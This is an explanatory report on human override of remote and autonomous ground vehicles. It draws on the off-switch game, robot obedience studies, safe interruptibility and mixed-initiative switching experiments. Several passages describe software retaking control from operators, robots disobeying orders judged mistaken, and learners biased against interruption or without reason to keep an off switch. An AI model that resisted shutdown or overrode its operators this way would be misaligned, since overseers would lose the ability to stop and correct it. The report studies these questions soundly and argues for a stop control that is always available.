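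The researchers compared ordinary joystick control with three ways of combining the commands. An equal blend set a to 0.5 whenever the person moved the stick. A takeover set it to 0. The third method set it according to how well the two commands agreed:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−6c))

c is the cosine of the angle between the two commands. The robot's command gets 99.8% of the weight when the two point the same way (c = 1), 50% when they are at right angles (c = 0) and 0.2% when they are opposed (c = −1).

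| Method | Success, simulation | Workload, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 44.0% | 49.0 | 34.5% | 53.8 |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 53.1 | 64.3% | 38.5 |
| Weighted by agreement | 75.0% | 31.1 | 67.2% | 41.2 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 32.2 | 77.4% | 36.2 |

The equal blend did not improve results in simulation. One task there required people to keep moving the arm against the software's command, and with half the weight they could do little more than cancel its movement. On the real arm, all three methods clearly beat the joystick alone, and a plain takeover had the highest success rate. The methods ranked differently in the two settings, so the study is weak evidence for any one of them, but it gives no reason to prefer an equal blend to a takeover.

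Weighting by agreement can override the operator's steering. In front of the rock, the operator and the robot both command 2 m/s forwards and differ only in steering. If the formula treats speed in metres per second and turn rate in radians per second as one command, c is 0.92 and the robot gets 99.6% of the weight. The vehicle passes the rock safely but on the side the operator rejected. To prevent this, an engineer would have to compare the steering separately.

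Zhou and colleagues' real arm responded within about 15 milliseconds, a twentieth of the cargo vehicle's delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Assistance for Resilient Haptic Teleoperation over a 5G Network* points out that many blending methods assume the operator's commands arrive without delay. On the cargo vehicle, the formula would combine the software's current view with the operator's response to an older image.

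### Letting the operator influence the plan

Trautman attributes the problem at the rock to averaging, which implicitly assumes that the operator and the robot each have only one possible course of action. He proposes considering several futures for each and choosing the most probable combination. For example, suppose the software rates the right-hand route at 0.55 and the left-hand one at 0.45, and estimates a 90% chance that the operator wants to go left. If only matching choices count, left scores 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.41, and right scores 0.55 × 0.1, or about 0.06. The vehicle goes left, taking a safe route even though the software rated it lower.

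Trautman proves that his full method is optimal, but only under a given model of how the operator, the robot and the surroundings will behave. Nobody knows that model in advance. The paper illustrates the method with thought experiments.

*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method with a similar effect, in which the operator never steers the robot directly. The operator sees the robot's planned path in a virtual-reality headset and, to change it, holds a trigger, moves the stick sideways and lets go. The software then lowers the relative cost of a strip of ground up to 5 metres to that side, and the planner looks for a new path. Obstacles keep the highest cost on the map, so a push to the left can make the planner more likely to choose the left-hand route around a rock but cannot send the robot into it.

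They designed it after people complained that an earlier version felt like "fighting against the robot", because the robot overrode their input once they stopped steering. Soldiers at Fort Bliss had made a similar complaint about the steerable waypoint. Changing the map makes the operator's influence last longer.

Two studies, each with 20 people in the final sample, compared the new shared-control method with ordinary switching between manual and autonomous driving. Participants guided a simulated robot through a forest with a control delay of 1 second, avoiding toxic pools that the robot could not detect. In the second study they also had to look out for animals. Navigation was about as efficient with either method, and shared control did not significantly reduce workload. Samples of 20 could miss a modest benefit, but the results give designers little reason to replace a simple switch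 with more complicated shared control.

### Software that can change the mode

Switching in the 2016 maze experiment was human-initiated, meaning that only the operator could change the mode. In robot-initiated switching only the software can change it, and in mixed-initiative switching either can. The main attraction of mixed initiative is that the software can act when the operator can't, for example because the link has failed or the operator is busy looking for drones and has left the vehicle stationary in manual control.

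The software then needs a way to recognise that something is wrong. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin describe one in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, which they posted in 2019. A planner uses a map without any unexpected obstacles to calculate how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The controller subtracts the actual speed to get an error, e, and smooths it to get E:

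E = 0.06e + 0.94 × previous E

Each new reading counts for only 6%, so a brief pause has little effect. If the robot stands idle, e is at its maximum of 0.1 m/s. The robot's top speed is 0.4 m/s, but its acceleration limits allow a command to differ from the current speed by no more than 0.1 m/s. Starting from zero, E after n updates is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ):

| Updates | E (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 |
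| 5 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.046 |
| 19 | 0.069 |
| 20 | 0.071 |

E therefore passes the controller's threshold of 0.07 m/s at the 20th update. With an error of 0.08 m/s, E would take 34 updates to pass the threshold, and with an error below 0.07 m/s it would never pass it. The researchers found these settings by replaying recordings from their 2016 maze experiment. They looked for values that would have made the software switch when people had, and penalised switches that nobody had made.

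The first version changed the mode whenever E passed the threshold, whether the operator or the robot was driving. It failed in a pilot test because it switched far too often. The threshold did not account for why progress was slow. An operator backing out of a corner produces the same maximum error as one who has abandoned the robot, although only the second needs help.

The researchers replaced the threshold with fuzzy logic, which allows a value to belong partly to two categories. An E of 0.07 is partly "medium" and partly "large". The new controller switches only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing. Given how the categories overlap, "large" begins to outweigh "medium" at about 0.074 m/s, so an idle robot triggers a switch after 22 updates instead of 20. An alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice then alert the operator to the active mode.

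### Mixed initiative in simulation and in a building

For the first experiment, 16 participants from the 2016 maze study came back seven months later. They drove through the same maze, with the same laser noise and card task, once with mixed initiative and once with robot-initiated switching. The researchers compared the results with the participants' earlier runs.

| Average | Human-initiated | Robot-initiated | Mixed initiative |
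|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 418.5 s | 392.3 s | 374.2 s |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Time for a set of cards | 40.0 s | 33.2 s | 34.5 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Mode changes | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

Mixed initiative was 44 seconds (about 11%) faster than human-initiated switching, and people did the card task about as fast as they did without a robot to control. One participant explained that even a neglected robot would "do something meaningful". The differences in collisions were not significant.

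Practice may account for part of the gain, because everyone had already driven the maze. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) supports this explanation, reporting that people improved with practice at both driving and a secondary task, and that mixed-initiative and human-initiated control performed equally in pure navigation. The software also did little, making 1.3 of the 13.6 mode changes in an average run and none for four of the 16 people.

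The comparison between mixed and robot-initiated switching is fairer, because participants did both after the same gap and the researchers varied the order. Letting the operator switch as well as the robot saved 18 seconds. This supports keeping the operator's button, although nobody had proposed removing it from the cargo vehicle.

The second experiment used a real robot in a university building. Twelve people drove it remotely through a corridor and into search areas to look for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After searching each area, the operator had to mark the finds and the robot's path on a paper floor plan. An unmapped box narrowed one entrance, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office.

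| Average | Manual | Human-initiated | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Mode changes | – | 9.08 | 15.08 |

Human-initiated switching was significantly faster than manual control. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. Its advantage in the simulation did not reappear, but the experiment doesn't show that the software made people slower.

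The clearest change was in the number of switches, which rose by six per run to 15.08. The software made 3.42 of these and the operators made 11.66, about two and a half more than when only they could switch. The operators probably made these extra switches to take control back.

### The conflict for control

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin use the term "conflict for control" when the operator and the software repeatedly take control from each other. Suppose an operator has told the robot to go to the centre of an office, then takes over and drives it towards a hazard sign to read it. Because the robot is no longer making progress towards the centre, the error grows until the software switches to autonomy and the robot turns back. The operator presses the button to continue towards the sign, but the error grows again and the software retakes control.

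The controller resets its error after each switch and then waits a couple of seconds before it can switch again. This did not prevent the conflict, because the participant and the software could disagree for longer than that. Participants said that some of the software's switches made sense, but that it was sometimes intrusive and kept them from driving freely. Runs took longer when the software switched more often, possibly because conflicts wasted time or because the software intervened more when a participant was already struggling.

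The controller works well only if the operator is willing to hand over control and whoever receives it can fix the problem, and both of these assumptions had failed. In the maze, which had only one route, people rarely wanted anything except progress towards the goal, but in the offices they sometimes had a better reason to go slowly or to go somewhere else.

On the cargo vehicle, such a conflict could be dangerous. Suppose the operator takes over to drive around a ditch that is missing from the map. The ideal route goes straight across the ditch at 2 m/s, while the operator drives north at 0.5 m/s, looking for the end of it. Because the controller doesn't account for the ditch, it rates this as bad driving. The software then takes control and heads for the next waypoint, across the ditch.

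### Attempts to reduce the conflict

Bruemmer and colleagues had a similar problem with an early version of their robot. When it got stuck, it started manoeuvring to free itself, and video recordings showed the operator and the robot competing for control. They changed the software so that the robot asked for permission first. This is easy to implement and understand, but it doesn't help if the operator is too busy to answer.

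Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin suggested predicting what the operator is trying to do. If the software recognises that the operator is heading for the hazard sign, it can stop measuring progress towards the centre of the room. They also suggested checking whether the operator is tired or busy with another task, so that the software does not hand control to someone who can't use it. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) applies this second idea in a controller that uses information about the operator's state.

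The software can also switch modes before trouble starts. In *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) divided a simulated robot's route into stretches, some with laser noise, rough ground or both. For each stretch, the software chose the mode in which the robot had coped better in earlier simulations. The operator could still change the mode at any time.

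Fourteen people produced usable data with both this controller and the older one by Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin. Participants said "conflict" aloud when they disagreed with a switch, and an experimenter separately counted each time they reversed a switch within 2 seconds.

| Average | Older controller | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.43 | 2.21 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 3.86 | 1.71 |
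| Completion time | 170.9 s | 177.8 s |
| Share of time in manual control | 36% | 45% |
| Response time in the secondary task | 7.9 s | 10.4 s |

The predictive controller reduced conflicts by about two thirds, and nine of the 14 participants preferred it. But the participants as a group were not significantly faster with it, and they responded more slowly to the secondary task, probably because they spent more time driving. They still had 2.21 conflicts in 178 seconds, which is one every 80 seconds, or nearly four on a five-minute cargo run.

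The software also had an advantage in the experiment that it would lack on a real track, because the researchers had programmed in which difficulties lay on each stretch. On the cargo route, the hard part is recognising the mud or the ditch in advance, and a controller that misses it would choose the wrong mode with no warning.

Better predictions may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. The one participant who preferred the older controller said it made silly mistakes that were easy to correct, whereas the new one might make "smarter mistakes that are harder to detect". Ramesh and colleagues conclude that such systems should explain their actions. A message such as "Switching to manual: laser unreliable ahead" would let the operator check the reason against the video. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) found that people's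 trust and understanding also grew as they got to know the robot.

Negotiation would replace the sudden switch with an exchange of proposals. *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level* (Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues, 2020) models how a person and a machine could reach a joint decision this way. On the cargo vehicle, the software might offer to drive, the operator might refuse because of the ditch, and the software might insist only in an emergency. At 2 m/s, the vehicle travels 4 metres during a 2-second exchange, so negotiation suits a vehicle that has stopped or a decision about the road well ahead.

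Researchers were still working out the basic theory in 2026. In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib propose a mathematical framework for deciding how, when and under what conditions a person should intervene. Ramesh and colleagues tested their predictive controller in simulation, so it is uncertain whether it would have prevented the conflicts in the university building.

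An engineer equipping the cargo vehicle now could avoid most of the problem by limiting what the software may do. If the software detects that a manual driver is making no progress, it can offer to take over and wait for a button press. If it detects an imminent collision, it can brake. It does not start driving by itself in either case. The vehicle may stand idle while the operator is busy, but it won't drive into the ditch because the software guessed the operator's intentions wrong.

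## When a human should be able to override the robot

Whether a human should be able to override the vehicle depends on who overrides it, what they make it do, when, and which of its functions they overrule. The cargo vehicle's operator should clearly be able to stop it before it drives into a ditch. It is less clear whether the operator should be able to drive it into something its scanner has detected, or whether a commander with an outdated view of the scene should be able to take the joystick from a driver who is steering around a tree.

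Stopping the vehicle takes the least knowledge, so anyone who sees that something is wrong can reasonably do it. Retasking it, or giving it a new goal, requires knowing where it should go, and steering it requires knowing what lies in the next few metres. A supervisor who has just looked up from another job is a poor judge of which way to steer.

The risk also depends on the function:

| Function | Reason to overrule it | What can go wrong |
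|---|---|---|
| Route planner | The operator knows that the trip is urgent, or knows of a hazard missing from the map | The operator picks a worse route, but usually has time to correct it |
| Collision guard | The guard treats tall grass as a wall | The vehicle hits something the operator can't see, within a second or two |
| Lost-link behaviour | The default response is wrong for this place | Nobody can correct a bad choice until the link returns |

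An operator can overrule the lost-link behaviour only in advance, by choosing a different response for that stretch of the route.

### The argument for a permanent override

The argument that a person should always have the last word rests on five premises:

1. The autonomy makes mistakes.
2. The operator can notice them.
3. The operator knows better what to do.
4. The operator's command arrives in time.
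5. The takeover does not create a worse danger.

The first has the most evidence behind it. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* describes trials in which robots had to reach goals only 160 to 350 metres away, and people still had to step in when a robot was about to enter terrain that could destroy it. But software improves, and an operator who takes over needlessly can cause accidents too. Suppose the software alone would cause 10 accidents in 1,000 trips, the operator prevents half of them, and needless takeovers cause one. The override then cuts the total from 10 to 6. If better software would cause only one accident in 1,000 trips, and the operator still prevents half and causes one, the override raises the total from 1 to 1.5. So the objection could one day be right, but off-road vehicles that need help every few hundred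 metres to a kilometre are far from that point.

Whether operators notice mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm through three tasks, 24 runs in all. People tended to take over after the arm's progress had stalled or reversed. The quality of the arm's action at that moment was nearly the same whether they intervened or not. If vehicle operators behave similarly, they will readily notice a vehicle twitching in front of a bush, which the software can report anyway. They may miss a vehicle driving smoothly at 2 m/s towards an undetected ditch, because it appears to be making good progress.

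A better display can partly answer this objection. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) points out that a robot may carry out part of an unsuitable motion before the operator can see its consequences, and describes a system that displays the planned motion in the real workspace before the robot moves. If the operator of the cargo vehicle could see its planned path drawn across the ditch, they would have several metres' more warning, provided they recognised the ditch.

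The third premise is doubtful as a claim about driving skill. Participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study gave corrections that were worse than their own full demonstrations of the task and didn't consistently bring the arm closer to success. However, an operator who is less skilled at driving than the software can still have decisive information that it lacks, for example that a bridge is down or that the delivery can wait. This is a good reason to let operators stop and retask a vehicle, but a weaker reason to let them steer it.

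Supervisors run short of time mainly when a hazard is close. At 2 m/s, a supervisor who first has to get oriented can't stop the vehicle in time for a ditch that becomes visible 5 metres ahead. If a waypoint is on the wrong side of a fence 50 metres ahead, the supervisor has 25 seconds to act. The override is therefore a reasonable safeguard against bad routes, but the vehicle has to handle sudden obstacles by itself. A late stop command is usually just less useful, but a late steering command can turn the vehicle into something it has already passed on the screen.

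Remote driving of robotaxis is the clearest evidence against the fifth premise. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counts five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, among 36 Tesla robotaxi incident reports to the US road-safety regulator. In Dallas, a car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. The operator took control, drove forward and touched the SUV at 0.4 mph. Another operator hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph. In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move, so an operator took over, accelerated, and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In the fourth crash, the car hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. The fifth, with a tree stump in Houston, was the first that Tesla formally listed as remotely driven, according to Electrek (2026). A safety monitor was behind the wheel in the fence and barricade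 crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in the crash data ended in a collision, but the data includes only crashes. Nobody can calculate how often takeovers end in collisions without knowing how many went well. The reports do show that a takeover can cause a stuck car to crash. Keeping a collision guard on and limiting the car to a low speed during the takeover might have prevented several of these collisions.

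The moment of transfer is also risky. *ROVE* (2026) cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch between the person's position and the robot's caused an abrupt jump at takeover, and the robot performed worse afterward. A vehicle's speed can jump in the same way if the joystick is in the wrong position.

### The off-switch game

Whether an override is worth having also depends on how often the person using it is wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a simple model. A robot is considering an action and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose it and let a person decide. Its objective is to benefit that person, but it can only estimate whether the action will do so.

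Suppose the cargo vehicle's planner finds a shortcut that is worth +10 with probability 0.6, because it saves time, and −10 with probability 0.4, because the vehicle gets stuck. Switching off is worth 0. The average values are:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- deferring to a person who is always right: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

When a robot is considering a shortcut, deferring to a person is better because the person blocks the shortcut only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

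Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. A good shortcut goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

If the person is wrong one time in ten (e = 0.1), the value of deferring is 5. At e = 0.4 it falls to 2, the value of acting at once, and at higher error rates deferring is worse than acting. In general, if a good outcome gains as much as a bad one loses, deferring is better when the person is wrong less often than the action is bad.

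A robot should be more willing to defer to a human when a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose a shortcut is good 95% of the time. If good and bad outcomes matter equally, the robot should defer only to an operator who errs less than 5% of the time. If a good outcome is worth 10 and a bad one −100, the expected value is 4.5 for acting and 9.5 − 14.5e for deferring, where e is the operator's error rate. The robot should then defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time.

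These calculations depend on the software's probabilities being right. If the planner wrongly rated the first shortcut at 0.95 instead of 0.6, the calculation would give it little reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person is not fully rational, a robot without uncertainty has no reason to keep its off switch working. It is safer for an engineer to do the calculation beforehand and build a stop that works whatever the planner's estimate is than to leave the decision to the software.

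Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people shouldn't have the switch. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red button would be irresponsible. They model human error by assuming that people err less when more is at stake:

probability of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here U is the action's value to the person, and β measures how erratic the person is. With β = 5, the person makes the wrong choice 12% of the time when 10 is at stake and 45% of the time when only 1 is. This describes a remote operator poorly, because a soldier hidden behind a crate greatly raises the stakes without changing the picture on the operator's screen.

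The game also leaves out any loss from waiting and any harm from stopping. The next table includes both for the first shortcut, where acting at once is worth 2.

| Situation | Value of deferring | Deferring beats acting if |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 6 − 10e | e is below 0.4 |
| Waiting for an answer costs 2 | 4 − 10e | e is below 0.2 |
| Being stopped costs 5 | 4 − 11e | e is below about 0.18 |
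| Being stopped costs 10 | 2 − 12e | never |

The last row resembles a railway crossing, where a stop may be as bad as the mistake it prevents.

A vehicle under supervised control doesn't normally wait for permission, though. It drives on unless the operator stops it. The operator can then make two different errors, missing a bad action (with probability m) or stopping a good one (with probability f), and the override is worth

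6 − 6f − 4m

An operator who has fallen asleep stops nothing, so the value is 6 − 4, or 2, the same as with no operator. An operator who misses 70% of the bad actions still improves the result if they needlessly stop fewer than 20% of the good ones. Needless stops usually do less harm than the formula implies, because the vehicle can resume. The fact that even a poor operator can help is a much stronger argument for keeping a stop control always available than the claim that operators are good judges. Steering has no such guarantee, because an operator who steers badly can make the result worse than it would have been with nobody watching.

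### Robots that weigh their orders

An operator can also give orders, which software could in principle follow or question. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that uses each order as evidence of what the person wants. They define its obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage" as how much more benefit it produces than a robot that always obeys.

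Suppose the cargo vehicle's operator has repeatedly chosen a tree line over a faster open road, and the software estimates that the operator cares more about cover than speed. The operator then clicks on the open road by mistake, and the vehicle takes the tree line anyway. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes errs, a robot that makes the best use of past orders does better on average than one that always obeys, though it must sometimes disobey to do so.

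But suppose the operator clicked on the open road because someone had mined the tree line, and the software doesn't model mines. Disobeying the operator would then destroy the vehicle. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot missing some of the features obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the blindly obedient one.

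The proposed remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order, the software calculates what it would have done based on that order alone. If its choice often differs from the order, its model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when the model was missing features, and equally well when the model was complete. For vehicles, frequent disagreement early in a deployment is a reason to distrust the software's model before distrusting the operator.

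Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, and should err on the side of obedience until then. They want a self-driving car to give control to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

Neither model fits driving well. The simulated people know what is good for them but sometimes choose badly, while a remote operator usually knows what they want but misjudges the vehicle's surroundings. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, each decision is independent of the last, but turning a vehicle changes its options a second later. Neither model includes radio delay, so orders can't go out of date. Both models count only the interests of the person giving the orders, so bystanders matter only if that person knows about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the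 case of a second human to future work.

### What a robot can learn from takeovers

Engineers can also use takeovers to improve the robot's autonomy. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *APPLI*, tried this with a Jackal, a small wheeled ground robot, using only four interventions on an obstacle course. Two were necessary because the planner couldn't find a way through and the robot was turning on the spot or backing up. In the other two, the robot was managing but performing poorly, for instance driving very slowly across open space.

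Each time, a researcher stopped the robot, took it back to where the trouble had begun, and drove that stretch by remote control. A program then searched for the planner settings, such as maximum speed and the gap to leave around obstacles, that best reproduced the person's driving. It raised the maximum speed from 0.5 to 1.91 m/s for open space and lowered it to 0.26 m/s for one narrow passage. A second program learned to recognise the four situations from sensor data. If its confidence was below 0.8, the robot used the default settings.

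The table gives average times over five runs, with 200 seconds as the penalty for getting stuck.

| Planner settings | Training course | Unseen course |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 134.0 s | 109.2 s |
| Learned from the two necessary takeovers | 77.4 s | 71.0 s |
| Learned from all four takeovers | 70.6 s | 59.0 s |
| Learned from a demonstration of the full course | 78.0 s | 62.0 s |

More human driving didn't help. Wang and colleagues suspect that the full demonstration was slower because the person drove too cautiously where the planner was already good. In 300 simulated courses, the settings from all four takeovers were significantly faster than the defaults in 44% and slower in 3%. With only the two necessary takeovers, the figures were 6% and 4%. An inattentive supervisor would probably make only the necessary takeovers, so the robot would learn to get unstuck but not to drive well. The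 researcher also walked behind the robot and could rewind each mistake, whereas a remote operator sees less and has to take over from wherever the vehicle has ended up.

The newer methods differ in how soon a correction takes effect. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) contrasts methods that retrain the whole driving policy later with its own method, which keeps the original policy fixed and updates a separate learned correction after each takeover. Fast updates are attractive for a robot arm in a laboratory, but on a one-tonne vehicle they can let one clumsy takeover affect the next trip, whereas retraining later gives engineers a chance to test the change first.

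It is also unclear what a robot should learn from a takeover. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the Sirius system treats takeovers both as corrections and as evidence of how much people trust the robot, while the RLIF system treats the start of a takeover as a penalty. If the cargo operator halts the vehicle because a soldier is crossing the track, a penalty would discourage good driving. Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give their robot a bonus for the steps in which a person is correcting it. If the bonus spread backwards to earlier steps, it would reinforce the mistakes that prompted the takeover, so they keep a separate estimate of the robot's success that excludes the bonus.

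*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, analyses how interruptions can bias a robot that learns by trial and error. Their example is a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it in, so it receives no reward. Working outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in and did not intend the interruptions to discourage outdoor work.

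Whether an override changes what a vehicle learns depends on the learning rule. Suppose a vehicle assigns a value of 9 to entering a grassy shortcut, because the best next step from there is worth 10 and the rule discounts future rewards by a tenth. The operator then stops it in the grass for an unrelated reason, and stopping there is worth 0. A method called Q-learning updates its estimate using the best available next step, so the value stays at 0.9 × 10, or 9. Another method, Sarsa, uses the step that actually followed, the forced stop. If it moves its estimate halfway towards the new result of 0, one interruption cuts the shortcut's value to 4.5.

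Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, and that Sarsa gets it if the update uses the action the robot would have chosen instead of the forced one. Their proof requires the robot to keep trying every action, so it allows some presses of the interrupt button to have no effect, though less often as learning goes on. That is unacceptable for an emergency stop on a real vehicle, but engineers could do this part of the training in simulation. They leave open whether all learning methods can be made safely interruptible.

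A robot should learn from being stopped at a ditch, but if it learns from every interruption, it may start to avoid places where people happen to stop it, so somebody has to record why each takeover happened. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends logs that separate autonomous driving, intervention and resumed driving, and that record what triggered the takeover, what the robot had proposed, what it did, and the outcome. It also distinguishes between takeovers that withdraw the robot from danger, which teach it what to avoid, and those that demonstrate how to finish the task. Without such records, the human's driving can hide the software's failures, and a fall in takeovers may only mean that operators are letting more failures happen.

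Many off-road planners learn before a trip, not during it, so a single stop can't bias them. Bias arises when engineers use the logs to train the next version.

### Four difficult cases

Three possible rules for overriding a vehicle differ in which operator commands they let through. Under the first, every command reaches the motors. Under the second, stop commands always work, but the vehicle accepts steering commands only under certain conditions, such as a fast link, fresh video and no detected obstacle in the way. Under the third, the collision guard blocks a dangerous command until the operator confirms it with a second deliberate action, such as pressing a separate button.

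The guard may stop the cargo vehicle in front of bushes that the operator can see are thin. If the operator's commands always override the guard, the vehicle pushes through at once. If the operator can't override the guard, the vehicle stays there until someone walks out to it. If overriding the guard takes an extra action, the vehicle gets through after a second or two. Feng and colleagues note that implementations differ in whether operators can force a command that the robot has rejected.

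Operators can start pressing a confirmation button out of habit. On one route, Jiao and colleagues' shape-only planner needed eight interventions because it treated passable ground as blocked. An operator who has confirmed eight times that the ground is passable will probably confirm the ninth time without looking. Reducing false alarms would improve safety more than making the button more elaborate.

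A soldier is kneeling behind a crate, outside the camera's view, and the operator steers towards the crate. The laser scanner detects the soldier. If the human's command always takes priority, the vehicle hits the soldier, and the operator may never understand why. The other two rules stop the vehicle, but under the third, the operator might mistake the warning for another false alarm caused by a bush and press the button to override the stop.

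*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that it can be best for a machine not to defer, even to a rational person, when each has information the other lacks. In its example, a person knows which version of an operating system is running, and an assistant has information about which version a piece of code works with. The operator and the vehicle also have different information: the operator knows the purpose of the trip, and the vehicle's scanner has detected the soldier. The screen should show "PERSON, 2 m, right" instead of "OBSTACLE", and the ordinary confirmation should not work when the scanner has detected a person.

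The detector might be reacting to a poncho on a fence post. Keeping the vehicle still could then lead to its loss or leave wounded soldiers without supplies. But the guard needs to block only movement towards the detection, so the operator can still back up and go around, or ask someone nearby to look.

Suppose a vehicle is descending a 10-degree slope at 2 m/s, its planned path is drifting towards a ditch, and the total delay has risen from 0.3 seconds to 1 second. The operator takes the joystick and steers away at 0.4 radians per second. By the time the vehicle responds to the centred stick, it has turned 23 degrees too far, compared with 7 at the normal delay. If the operator's commands always take priority, nothing prevents this overshoot. Requiring a second action, such as a button press, doesn't help either, because the operator already intends the command and the extra step delays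 it further.

Conditional steering is the only one of the three rules that addresses the delay. If the operator can see 5 metres ahead and reacts within a second, the rule could still allow joystick control below about 1.2 m/s, because the vehicle can stop within those 5 metres on this slope. The operator could also retask the vehicle by placing a waypoint on the safe side of the slope and leaving the quick corrections to the onboard software. The operator can still order an immediate stop, but from 2 m/s the vehicle travels nearly 11 metres before stopping, including the distance covered during the reaction time and the delay.

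A rule that the human always overrides the robot doesn't settle which human has control when two operators disagree. Suppose the driver wants to steer left around a fallen tree, but the commander has heard that the left verge is mined and wants to go right. Authority codes determine who may drive, but they are based on rank, and the lower-ranking person may have the better view. Requiring a second action to confirm an override doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because both people are sure.

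Either person should be able to stop the vehicle, but only one should be able to steer it. The vehicle can accept a stop from either of them, whereas combining a left turn from one with a right turn from the other may take it straight into the tree. However, if three people can stop the vehicle and each does so needlessly on 2% of trips, about 6% of trips will include a needless stop, which is serious under drone attack. The vehicle also needs a rule for starting again, or the two could keep fighting for control by stopping and restarting it in turn. The simplest rule is that the vehicle stays put until the person who stopped it agrees to restart it or a named superior overrules them.

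### Choosing a rule

| Case | The human always wins | Stop always, steer conditionally | Guard yields to a second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless brush | Drives through at once | May strand the vehicle | Drives through after confirmation |
| Unseen person | Hits the person | Stops | Stops, unless the operator confirms out of habit |
| Slope, slow link | Allows late steering | Limits speed or refuses steering | Doesn't help |
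| Two operators | Doesn't say who wins | Either can stop, one can steer | Doesn't say who wins |

"The human always wins" is the easiest rule to explain and works best when the scanner is broken or caked in mud, but it does worst where a mistake would be fatal. The second rule works best overall. It fails in the brush, which is probably the most common of the four cases, but adding the confirmation button fixes that.

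For the cargo vehicle, the combined rule would let any authorised person stop it at any time. One operator could retask it freely and steer it at a speed that suits the delay. By pressing a second button, that operator could also drive it through something the guard had classified as vegetation, but only at a crawl and for a few metres per press. No experiment seems to have compared these rules directly, so the case for combining them rests on reasoning and evidence from other kinds of robot. The ban on driving towards a detected person is the hardest part to justify, because somebody has to decide in advance how many stranded vehicles to accept to prevent one death. A delivery company working in a street can reasonably accept many. An army supplying troops under fire may accept fewer, but it should decide before the trip, since an operator with a blocked vehicle and a drone overhead would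 struggle to make that choice well.

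## What laws, military policy and safety standards require

None of the main laws and standards for ground robots requires joystick takeover, though several require a way to stop the vehicle. Which ones apply to the cargo vehicle depends on where it works, whether it carries a weapon, and whether its maker designed it for an army.

### What a remote supervisor may do under EU law

From 20 January 2027, new machines sold in the EU must meet the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). The 2006 Machinery Directive covers machines that reach the market before that date, with no overlap between the two, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

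The old directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. The new regulation adds "autonomous mobile machinery", which performs its essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator, and a supervisor who checks on it from a distance. The supervisor works through a "supervisory function", a device that receives information and alerts and can send the machine three kinds of order:

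- stop
- start
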